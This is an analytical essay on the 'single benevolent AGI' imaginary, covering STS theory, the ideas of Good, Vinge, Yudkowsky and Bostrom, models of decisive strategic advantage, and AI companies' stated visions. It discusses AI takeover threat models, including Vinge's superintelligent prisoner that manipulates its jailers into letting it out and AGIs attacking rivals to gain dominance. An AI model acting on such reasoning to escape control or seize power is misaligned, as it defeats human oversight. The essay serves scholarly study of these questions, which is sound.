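# The idea of a single benevolent AGI and its effects on policy

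## What is a sociotechnical imaginary?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, though researchers have not agreed on a definition. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behavior match what people intend or value.

Much talk about AGI assumes the single-AI picture, in which someone builds one unified, beneficial AGI or superintelligence that serves or guides all of humanity. There are two main alternatives. In the many-AIs picture, also called multipolar, many powerful AIs with different owners or aims compete, cooperate and check one another. In the tool picture, AI remains a set of instruments or services that people direct, and no general, independent agent appears.

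Each of these pictures comes with a view of who ought to hold power in the future it describes. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another, call such visions sociotechnical imaginaries once enough people and institutions share them. Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, applies the term to AI and argues that general intelligence and superintelligence never belonged to AI as a science. In this account, the researchers who named the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 wanted to model intelligent behaviour and check the models against living originals, and a model that outdid its original would undermine that check. That is a narrow reading, since the same workshop's proposal conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Still, people were arguing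 about superintelligence long before anyone could test one, and a shared vision can have a lot of influence when there is nothing to test.

### The definition and its parts

The term "sociotechnical imaginary" comes from *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009), a study of nuclear power that applied it only to nations' visions for their own scientific and technological projects. Sheila Jasanoff redefined it in *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), a book she edited with Sang-Hyun Kim, as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Under this definition, the people who hold such a vision share an idea of a social order that advances in science and technology could bring about, and that would in turn support more such advances. Scholars in science and technology studies call this mutual influence co-production. *Shaping the future*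 (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 papers that use the concept, treats the 2015 redefinition as the turning point.

A sociotechnical imaginary must be *collectively held*, so one person's vision doesn't qualify, however influential the person. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* of Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, individuals' visions become imaginaries only when they "take hold in other minds" and people start working to make them real. The group can be much smaller than a country, and the page's examples include foundations, technology companies such as IBM and Apple, environmental groups and whole professions. So a few AI companies could in principle hold an imaginary that most citizens have never heard of.

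*Institutionally stabilised* means that organisations have built the vision into budgets, laws, agencies and routines, so that it outlasts the enthusiasm of the people who first proposed it. Many visions never reach this point. Hendriks and colleagues describe a study by Christiansen and Carton of negative emissions technologies, which remove carbon dioxide from the air, in Sweden. Technical experts and some policymakers backed the vision, but it did not stabilise because it had little resonance in the wider society.

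*Publicly performed* means that people act the vision out in public. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society gives the example of President Kennedy's speech on going to the moon, which set out an idea of America's place in the world along with the technical goal. Another example is the Lisbon Agenda of 2000, the European Union's plan to become the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy. Performance alone is not enough to establish a vision. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a research proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling for a project starting in 2007, already reported a growing suspicion in Europe that the agenda was largely rhetoric.

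In the definition of a sociotechnical imaginary, "desirable" means desirable to the people who hold the vision. One chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* describes how the personal vision of Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and colonial politician, grew into a collective imaginary that supplied the infrastructure of a racist state (BSLS review, 2017). His vision covered mining, agriculture and the use of architecture to separate people. *Capturing the invisible* (Rudek, 2021) quotes a passage of the book that extends the definition to visions of resistance against an undesirable future. This matters for AI because hopes and stories of catastrophe often come from the same people.

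### Nuclear power in two countries

In their original case, Jasanoff and Kim compared how the United States and South Korea developed and regulated nuclear power. People in both countries had long connected the technology with their idea of the nation, but in different ways. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and therefore needed "containment". In South Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development". The state imported nuclear technology and built it into the country's scientific, technological and political practices.

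The two visions made the two governments answerable for different failures. Officials who have promised containment must answer for a leak, while those who have promised development must also answer for falling behind. Jasanoff and Kim argue that this difference underlay the governments' very different responses to the same shocks, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and the spread of the anti-nuclear movement.

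In their proposal, Jasanoff and colleagues describe a similar contrast over stem cell research. In 2005 the celebrated South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-Suk turned out to have fabricated results on cloned human embryos. In one poll nearly 70 percent of South Koreans still wanted to give his team a second chance, provided it really had the "indigenous technology" for one of the main steps. Jasanoff and colleagues argue that Koreans judged the scandal by what it meant for the nation's technological and economic future. Germans debated the same science as a conflict between innovation and the danger of using potential human beings as instruments, and Americans as a fight between rival groups of citizens.

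In the nuclear comparison, vision and policy clearly fitted together in each country, but two cases cannot separate the effect of the vision from the effects of other differences. The United States and South Korea also differed in wealth, energy supply and, until the late 1980s, how democratic they were. A poor country short of fuel might well have built reactors under any vision.

Not every Korean shared the Korean imaginary. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* later examined Buan, a rural town where a planned nuclear waste repository set experts, activists and residents against one another between 2003 and 2005. Local people had their own visions, but these stayed marginal while others made the decisions. A "national" vision may belong to the people with access to the ministries, and the same doubt applies to any vision attributed to "humanity".

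### Forecasts, slogans, ideologies

A sociotechnical imaginary combines a forecast of what will happen with a claim about what ought to happen; Jasanoff and colleagues call imaginaries both descriptive and prescriptive. Events can show the forecast to be wrong, but people seldom abandon an imaginary when a predicted date passes, because the missed date doesn't refute the claim about what ought to happen. Someone who expected AGI by a certain year can move the year and keep the same picture of what AGI is for.

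*The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, an introduction by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, states that discourse alone does not define an imaginary, which often goes with active uses of state power and the management of dissent. "Atoms for development," for example, would have been only a slogan if the South Korean state had printed it on posters and changed nothing else.

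An ideology is a general set of beliefs about how to run a society, and a person can hold one without any technology in mind. Two people with the same politics can want very different things from nuclear power or AI. Still, the line between imaginaries and ideologies is blurry, and differences between such concepts are notoriously hard to define, according to the program. Its introduction distinguishes imaginaries more clearly from policy agendas, describing them as less explicit, less tied to one issue or goal, and less politically accountable. Voters can reject a bill, but they don't get to vote on a background picture of where technology is heading.

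### Promises and vanguards

The sociology of expectations is one of two related ideas that address what the imaginary leaves out. It deals with narrower claims, which Borup and colleagues defined in 2006 as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". As Barkett summarises its central argument in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a promise that a technology will work attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the technology more likely to work. The promise can then look, in hindsight, like a good forecast. But a technology can also attract heavy investment and never arrive.

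Expectations serve immediate purposes, while imaginaries are broader. Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference with Meyer's 2019 study of "Industry 4.0", a German campaign for digital manufacturing. Firms and industry associations used the label to justify particular purchases and business models. These specific promises drew much of their appeal from a broader vision of Germany's industrial future and competitiveness. In AI, "this model will automate accounting" is an expectation, while "AGI will lift all of humanity" could be an imaginary.

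A vanguard vision, an idea from the STS scholar Stephen Hilgartner, is a technological future that the small group building the technology puts forward before society shares it. In Barkett's account, the vanguard also claims the authority to define which futures are possible, which are desirable and which to avoid, and it exercises that authority through speeches, essays and demonstrations. Only some vanguard visions become imaginaries. For the single-AI picture, "vanguard vision" is the more cautious label to start from, because it requires only that some prominent builders hold the vision and say so. Calling the picture an imaginary also requires showing that other people have taken it up and that institutions have begun to act on it.

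### How researchers study imaginaries

Sociotechnical imaginaries are easiest to study through texts. For example, *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-style texts, one from each of three camps. It applies the same four sets of questions to each text: what future the writer wants, who wins and loses in it, where AI fits in the longer history of science and technology, and how much say people have over the outcome. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that AI could wipe out humanity, the investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to develop faster, and the Distributed AI Research Institute concentrates on communities that existing technology harms. One text per camp is a small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call the result a snapshot.

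Close reading can reveal what a writer assumes without arguing for it, but it cannot show how readers interpreted the text. Barkett acknowledges this limit in a study of two essays by the heads of AI companies. Official documents also favour the imaginations of elites, so the *Methodological Pointers* of Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society recommends mixing sources, including interviews, fieldwork, advertising, film, and public controversies, where less powerful groups are easier to hear. Novels are also useful sources, since they can shape public debate long after publication. For example, opponents of genetically modified crops still use the word "Frankenfoods", which comes from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*.

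Comparison reveals what people in one place take for granted. Hendriks and colleagues recount how Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff compared three countries' attempts to copy an innovation model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Britain confined the model to Cambridge University, Portugal made it a nationwide network for catching up with richer countries, and Singapore made it part of a global alliance to offset its small size. Someone reading only the British papers would probably have mistaken the British version for the model itself. Scholars have since compared several governments' AI strategies in the same way. According to the Harvard guide, this kind of comparison is not necessarily meant to find a causal connection that holds across cases.

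The Harvard list of methods omits surveys, though the 2007 project used a poll when it suited the argument. This is odd, because whether people hold a vision *collectively* depends partly on how many of them hold it, which can't be learned from reading alone. Surveys can measure how many people hope for AGI or fear it, and how this varies by country or age. They are worse at capturing more detailed visions, because a respondent who agrees that "AI will benefit humanity" may be imagining one machine, thousands of machines, or improvements to their phone. Survey results also don't show whether any ministry or company has acted on the belief.

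### Objections to the concept

One complaint is that Jasanoff and Kim designed the concept for states. Their 2009 definition was explicitly about nation-specific projects, and critics have faulted research in this tradition for putting experts and governments ahead of the ordinary people who live with the technology. *Renewing the Future*, a paper on energy transitions, replies that imaginaries belong to no particular scale, and that even the nuclear study was meant to ask how ordinary people come to adopt a national vision. That is a fair account of the intent, but extending the concept to other bodies still takes some work. Barkett, who applies it to AI companies, has to justify doing so by what such visions do, since companies lack the democratic mandate and coercive power behind a state's vision.

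The concept is also broad and often used loosely. Hendriks and colleagues found 1,823 publications that cited its founding texts by the end of 2021. They shortlisted 612 and then excluded half of those, largely because they mentioned imaginaries only in passing or summarised the idea without adding to it. Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, points to how much the definition packs into one sentence; if the parts can vary independently, it is unclear whether two "imaginaries" are the same sort of thing. *Unboxing the imaginary*, a study of high-tech developers, includes the objection that such broad concepts make it harder to study how people actually imagine futures. Maxigas and ten Oever, in *Overcoming Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, think the concept has reached the limits of its explanatory power and does not account well enough for unequal power over infrastructure. Their point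 about infrastructure has some force for AI, because a handful of firms own the data centres.

The most serious objection concerns cause. Rudek observes that the definition does not explain why or how a particular vision becomes collectively held, and leaves open how anyone would measure its effects. *Renewing the Future* warns more strongly against treating an imaginary as an independent variable that drops "ready-made into history" and drives events. On this view, the vision itself needs explaining, and the concept is a tool for interpreting how people came to find one future natural and others unthinkable.

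The founders themselves have not always been so careful. In the 2007 proposal, they wrote that imaginaries can shape technological design and channel public spending, which are causal claims, whatever the method behind them. A researcher could easily make the same mistake with AI by finding the single-AI picture in a company's essay and a similar phrase in a government strategy, then concluding that the essay produced the strategy. Both writers may have been responding to the same events, or the officials may have already wanted the policy and borrowed the phrase to sell it. To show influence, the researcher would need to know who showed the picture to which officials, and what those officials were planning before they saw it.

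## Where did the idea of one benevolent AI come from, and what does it assume?

The single-AI picture is decades older than the companies now trying to build AGI. Much of it goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines took over all the problems of science and nobody needed to work. He thought this could end in utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

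Those machines were plural, and the idea of a single machine came three years later, as a safety measure. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wanted "only one of these futuristic oracles, under the control of the United Nations", because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit by satellite and would presumably decide to merge, which Good called a possible route to world government. The tone is half joking. Good thought the machines would make an effective *deus ex machina* if their advice was sensible and they came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

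In 1965 Good gave the best-known form of the argument, that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) but rejected the condition, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He reasoned that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually offer "helpful advice" that also let the prisoner out. Built-in rules would fail too, he argued, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a weaker machine, and commercial competitors would build the stronger one.

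If Vinge is right, the United Nations can't control Good's oracle, and a good outcome depends on the machine's benevolence instead of the political control Good had relied on. Vinge said little about how to make the machine benevolent, beyond remarking that people are "the initiators" and have some freedom to set the initial conditions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky spent the following years working on those initial conditions, under the name "Friendly AI". *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) described the plans of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A project would have to keep an AI's goal stable while the AI rewrote itself, choose something nice for it to do, and design the goal so that it didn't wipe out the human species by accident, which was the hard part. For example, an AI that had learned to make humans smile might cover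 the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The project also had to finish before anyone else started a careless version. In Yudkowsky's account, one AI matters because there is a race and the first to finish determines the outcome.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a fast intelligence explosion might give the leading project enough of an advantage to form a singleton. By then, the reason for expecting one AI had changed. Good had wanted one machine so that machines wouldn't fight, while the later argument was that whoever came first could stop everybody else.

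### Four meanings of "single"

"Single" can mean one running system, as in older science fiction, where the AI is one computer that has one train of thought and can be unplugged. It can also mean one model running as many copies, each on its own task, which is how AI companies work now. It can mean one developer, a company or government that owns the leading AI, whether that is one model or several. Finally, it can mean one coordinating authority, which Bostrom calls a singleton.

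A singleton need not be a machine. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligence, and a moral code that spreads because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. In a mailing-list post, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the idea "does not imply a unity of mind" and that a singleton could contain many independent minds, including human ones.

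These meanings have different consequences. An off switch works on one running system but does much less against a model with copies in a hundred data centres. Copies of one model also share its faults, so if one makes a mistake under odd conditions, the others are liable to make it too. If there were only one developer, governments could still regulate it. Good had already noticed that machines can be hard to count, because if they communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one or several.

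An argument for a single authority is easily mistaken for an argument for a single AI. Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers can't, such as arms races, a wasteful scramble to colonise space, and evolutionary pressures that nobody would choose. Those are reasons to want a single authority, but they don't show that it should be an AI, still less one AI with one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from one company.

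### From a head start to world domination

The argument that the first advanced AI project will end up in charge needs five premises:

1. AI becomes able to do AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next (recursive self-improvement).
2. One project's lead is long compared with the time its AI takes to double in capability.
3. The project keeps the lead, because its discoveries don't leak and its rivals don't combine.
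4. Its AI turns capability into power over the world before anyone catches up.
5. The project, or its AI, uses that power to stop every rival for good.

If the first four premises hold, the winner has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, which *Superintelligence* defines as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". None of the listed premises implies that the winner would be benevolent. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, people who want to race for AGI rarely use Bostrom's term, though Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority".

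If the premises were independent, giving each a 70 percent chance would give the whole chain about a 17 percent chance. They aren't independent, because very fast self-improvement would make most of the others more likely, which is why so much of the disagreement is about speed.

Vinge expected the old rules to disappear "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Today's models already help with AI research, but training a successor takes months, and chips and electricity also take time to arrive. If a training run takes three to six months, a six-month lead is worth one or two generations of models. Returns also seem to diminish, since each further cut of the same size in a language model's error takes a multiple of the resources the last one took. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, lasted for decades, but only because more and more researchers worked on it.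 The need for more researchers would be a smaller obstacle if AI supplied them, so past trends don't settle how fast AI will improve.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain such an advantage without a sudden leap in AI. He claims that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes history run 10 to 100 times faster than it did during the Industrial Revolution, a thirty-year lead shrinks to between about four months and three years, and a company might plausibly be that far ahead.

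Kokotajlo argues that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if the rest of the world combined invents more. Every project can use the public discoveries, so the one with the most secrets is ahead. Leaks would narrow the gap, but the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo puts the chance that one project could gain such an advantage this way at over 30 percent.

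The post explicitly presents this as an argument by analogy, and the analogy gets weaker at the end. Kokotajlo's story concludes with a six-month lead, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If change is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and it reaches the thirty-year mark only at 60 times or more.

Turning capability into power is the least examined step. In 2014 Katja Grace's online reading group, *Superintelligence 7*, discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this estimate was too high, because a project could dominate the world without outproducing it, by focusing on something narrower, such as armies, or by stealing. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold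 rise would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. (The team would produce about $10 trillion a year, when the world was producing roughly $80 trillion.) Christiano also thought governments were more likely to confiscate the assets of a company that grew too rich than the company was to steal from others.

Participants also argued over the example of the few hundred Spaniards who brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Sceptics said the Spaniards had help from smallpox and many local allies. Kokotajlo, who joined the thread years later, answered that an AGI would have allies too, and might look more like an adviser to one side in a world war than a robot army. That seems right as a warning about what to look for, but it also means the AI's success would depend on human politics, and its speed on how quickly people could be persuaded.

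It is also uncertain whether the leader would use its advantage. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence with the brief American monopoly on nuclear weapons, when the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it could build its own. The comparison is meant to show how strong the incentive is, but the United States didn't strike, and it let something like a decisive advantage lapse. Participants in the reading group doubted that the few bombs of 1945 would have been enough. An AI without scruples about using its advantage might not let it lapse, and a well-meaning project might not want to either. Kokotajlo suggests that the winner could help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects, which is quite close to what Good had in mind in 1962.

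### What a six-month lead is worth

If the leader and the follower both double their capability every D months, a leader L months ahead is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 3.6 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 3.2 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 10 | 4,096 |

A six-month lead can amount to a slightly better product or an overwhelming advantage, which explains why people who agree about who is ahead can disagree about how much the lead matters.

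The middle column is close to the pace of real progress on one measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of the (largely software) tasks that models can complete doubles every few months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts the task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. If the leader's model can manage 27-hour tasks and that length doubles every 3.6 months, a follower six months behind would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours.

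Task length doesn't measure power, however. A model that can finish a 27-hour programming job doesn't have 3.2 times the money, soldiers, factories or political influence of a model that stops at eight and a half hours, and the follower's staff can often break the long job into shorter ones. The tasks also end with a person or a test checking the result, and coups and wars have no such check. METR's trend describes a whole industry that is adding chips and researchers as fast as it can, so it doesn't measure how fast an AI would improve itself.

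Under this formula, the factor by which the leader is ahead also stays the same over time. If both projects double every 3.6 months, a leader that is 3.2 times ahead this year will still be 3.2 times ahead next year. The leader pulls further ahead only if its doubling time becomes shorter than the follower's. If returns diminish, the follower narrows the gap.

### One winner or many

Some writers on AI now call the expectation of one dominant AI "AI monotheism" and the expectation of many "AI polytheism". People who expect many AIs accept that success breeds success, but point out that no empire ever took over the world. One reason is that officials in large human organisations start to serve themselves. AIs might avoid this, since copies of one model could exchange information far faster than people can talk, and might not betray one another. The other reason is that rivals form coalitions.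 In long strategy games, human players join forces against whoever is ahead, which computer opponents usually fail to do.

The lead-time formula gives a rough idea of when a coalition could beat the leader. If we generously assume that capability turns directly into power, four rivals together could beat a leader 3.2 times stronger than each of them, but beating a leader 64 times stronger would take 65. So the coalition argument is good against a modest lead and nearly useless against a very large one. Kokotajlo adds that rivals would find it harder to pool AI research than to join a trade embargo, because so much of the research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He also says that a coalition that did pool its research would amount to one very large project. Weaker states don't reliably gang up on the strongest one either, and two or three rival blocs might be more likely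 than a single alliance of all the rivals.

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, replaces the size of the lead with a comparison of times. Their basic model has two AGIs. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. One AI wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

If an attack takes ten days to prepare, a defence takes five, and the second AGI is seven days behind the first, the attack comes on day ten and the defence isn't ready until day twelve. With a lag of four days, the defence is ready on day nine and both AGIs survive. The time an AGI needs to develop before it can attack or defend doesn't affect the result, because it is the same for both. In one of the paper's examples, someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take only days, should put the chance of a single winner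 at 92 percent or more.

On these assumptions, a six-month lead could be decisive even with slow doubling, provided that an attack is quick and only another AGI can stop it. Much of this result is built into the model, which doesn't let the AGIs bargain, assumes an attack always works against an unprepared opponent, and leaves out human efforts to detect and disable a dangerous AGI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax some of their other assumptions later in the paper, including the limit to two AGIs. I think the model is most useful for showing which facts matter, above all how long a devastating attack takes and whether defences can be ready beforehand.

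Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards the view that many AGIs would be safer than one. If each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, a single dominant AGI has only a 10 percent chance of sharing them, while a large population would include a minority of powerful allies that might protect people or bring them into a coalition. The danger of having many is a long war between AIs that kills people as bystanders. The argument also assumes that each AGI's chance of sharing humanity's values is independent of the others'. If most of the AGIs are copies of a few models, or come from similar training methods, their values will tend to be good or bad together, and having many of them gives much less protection than it seems to.

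Bostrom thought a singleton more likely than not, but he also stated the main worry about it, that if a singleton goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad". A failing state can copy its neighbours, lose people to them, or be conquered by them, but a singleton has no neighbours. With many AIs, people can also learn from early mistakes. Few researchers in 2015 could have devised a method for aligning today's language models without first seeing some. But competition may erode good values, because an AI that spends some of its resources on helping people grows more slowly than one that doesn't.

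Computer security good enough to stop a malign AI from sabotaging its rivals would also stop a benevolent one from doing so. It therefore makes a world of many AIs more likely, whether or not anyone wants that.

### Whose good?

If one AI does win, it needs to serve somebody's good to be benevolent, and it needs some way of finding out what that good is. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is an unusually detailed attempt to explain how it could do this. The AI would act on what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer.

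Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it has a diamond in it. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to murder Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. The AI can see that Fred's real motive is hatred, and that Fred wishes he hated nobody. If Fred became that person, the plan would horrify him, so the AI doesn't count the murder as something Fred wants.

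Combining the wishes of billions of people is harder. Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of a wish to count as well as the number of people who share it, so a strong, settled wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60 percent. He also thought it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where people's wishes diverge, the AI would leave the options open. If those wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would have to fail visibly and safely. An AI that followed these rules might do rather little, unlike one that cures every disease and settles every war.

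The proposal was only a starting point. Yudkowsky wanted the first AI to work out what system humanity would prefer and then replace itself with that system, which might not be an AI. While still writing the proposal, he decided that the rules about strength of agreement might not belong in the starting design, and he warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

One reader, Christian Rovner, objected that 80 percent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. Yudkowsky agreed that the design didn't rule this out. He argued that an AI can learn of an inalienable right only from people who believe in it, and that programmers who wrote a bill of rights in advance would be imposing their own views on everyone else. He expected that if he tried to list ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look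 at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. This would depend heavily on one person's judgment, and the judge would face questions that Yudkowsky admitted he couldn't answer himself.

To decide whose good counts, the AI in Yudkowsky's proposal would begin with the people alive today. Chimpanzees would get a say only if humanity's extrapolated wishes gave them one, and the weight given to future generations would depend on how much the living care about them. Yudkowsky wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," acknowledging that starting from everyone would not make the programmers neutral.

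A deeper problem is that the extrapolation may have no definite answer. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become the tribe's next chief with a computer scientist absorbed in a question about a mathematical game. To find out what the hunter-gatherer would want with more knowledge, somebody has to decide what to teach, and in what order. One teacher would send the pupil to church, another to an online forum about rational thinking, and each would call the result wiser. Unless people's wishes converge whatever they are taught, and in whatever order, whoever designs the extrapolation for Yudkowsky's AI is choosing the answer. Nobody has shown that they converge, and a benevolent AI that serves all of humanity needs at least some convergence, unless it keeps to a few rules that almost everyone can accept.

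### Is the picture religious?

A single all-powerful AI that knows what people truly want and wishes them well resembles the God of monotheism, and some readers conclude that the idea is religion in technical language. The texts do contain religious language. Good used the phrase *deus ex machina*. Vinge imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and ended by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson, who described God as what mind becomes once it has outgrown human comprehension.

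Vinge imagined more than one god, and he hoped to become one of them. Yudkowsky explicitly rejected the comparison of his proposed system to a god. He listed as an advantage of his proposal that "at no point does humanity turn its destiny over to an external god", and he said that the system would have no moral authority and that people would be free to disagree with it. He did keep "Applied Theology" as a fallback, because he thought an external god was better than being dead.

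These writers' reasons for expecting or wanting one AI are also secular: superpowers might fight, rivals might be careless, and separate states can't solve some problems. A reader can reject each reason without taking any view on religion. Resemblance alone doesn't show that Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky or Bostrom took the idea from religion, and evidence of borrowing would have to come from their letters, drafts or upbringing. Religion may explain the idea's spread better than its origin. People who grew up with the idea of a single, benevolent, all-knowing power can easily imagine another one, and they may not ask who chose its values.

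## What future do the AI companies' own documents describe?

The companies trying to build AGI have published accounts of the future they want, and none of these accounts describes one AI that runs the world. Most promise an AI for every person, and one describes a single model running as millions of copies. In several of the newer documents, the companies say they want to avoid a superintelligence in the hands of a few.

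OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which is still on its website, gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since written two essays about what comes next. In "The Intelligence Age", from September 2024, he forecast that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Two to four thousand days would mean 2030 to 2035. Nine months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started".

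In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei assumes that powerful AI arrives fairly soon and asks what the next five to ten years might look like "if everything goes right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in July 2025. OpenAI published two more texts in 2026. In April, Altman (2026) listed five principles in *Our principles*. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), set out the company's plan in *Built for broad benefit*.

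| Document | How many AIs, and what is single | Who controls them | Who builds them | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | "Systems", number open; nothing single | Unclear; OpenAI expects some influence over deployment | OpenAI or another project | All of humanity |
| Altman, "The Intelligence Age", 2024 | A team of AIs per person; nothing single | Users | Unnamed; whoever builds enough chips and power plants | As many people as possible, if computing gets cheap |
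| Amodei, 2024 | Millions of copies of one model | A coalition of democracies sets the terms | AI companies working with democratic governments | Everyone, though poor countries need deliberate help |
| Altman, 2025 | "A brain for the world", personalised; single only as an image | Users, within limits that society sets | "The whole industry" | Everyone |
| Meta, 2025 | One per person, from a single provider | Users | Meta | Everyone |
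| Altman, April 2026 | General AI in as many hands as possible | Users and democratic processes; OpenAI adjusts the limits | OpenAI, among others | Everyone |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | One "personal AGI" per person, plus an automated researcher | People, with an international body able to slow development | OpenAI, among other leading labs | Everyone |

### How many AIs?

Bostrom's singleton does not appear in any of the seven documents. The nearest thing to it is a coalition of democracies, rather than an AI, in Amodei's essay. Amodei wants the coalition to get ahead by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that support it, until even its opponents were better off accepting the deal. If this worked, the coalition could set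 terms for everyone, but it would consist of separate governments, which can quarrel, leave or lose elections.

Amodei also comes closest to describing a single AI. He prefers the term "powerful AI" because he thinks "AGI" carries too much hype and science fiction. The term means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each thinking at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could do unrelated jobs or work together, perhaps with extra training for some groups. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

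The word "country" makes the copies sound more independent of one another than they would be. Citizens of a real country grow up in different families and disagree, while copies of one model share its faults. Altman makes the related point that with ChatGPT, "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" can do a lot of harm. Amodei has since used the image as a warning, since a country can be a rival power as well as a workforce. According to Fortune (2026), his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" describes a country of geniuses as possibly "the single most serious national security threat" in a century.

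Grammar may be part of the reason readers so often think the companies promise one AI when they don't. OpenAI's Charter uses "AGI" twelve times, never as "an AGI" or "AGIs". The word is a mass noun, like "electricity", so it doesn't indicate how many systems there will be. OpenAI's definition does use a plural, "highly autonomous systems", but the mission statement is as true of a billion machines as of one. A reader who already pictures a single benevolent machine will find nothing in it that contradicts that picture.

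"The Gentle Singularity" is similarly ambiguous. Altman writes that the industry is building "a brain for the world", which sounds like one mind, and in the next sentence that it will be "extremely personalized". He proposes that the industry first solve alignment, so that AI systems pursue "what we collectively really want over the long-term", and then make superintelligence cheap and widespread. This plan requires finding out what people would collectively want, a difficulty that Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition also raised. Altman leaves that question to a conversation that he says "the world" should start soon.

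By 2026 OpenAI was describing a future with many AGIs. One of the company's three goals in Altman and Pachocki's plan is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". The term "AGI" occurs only twice in the April principles, which are more than twice as long as the Charter. On the German technology site heise, *OpenAI redefines its mission* contrasts the Charter's concern for safety and long-term risk with the new emphasis on who gains economically. OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the Charter, but the newer principles omit some of its commitments, including a promise to help a rival that got close to AGI first. Altman promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change" but doesn't mention the Charter.

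### Personal AIs from a few providers

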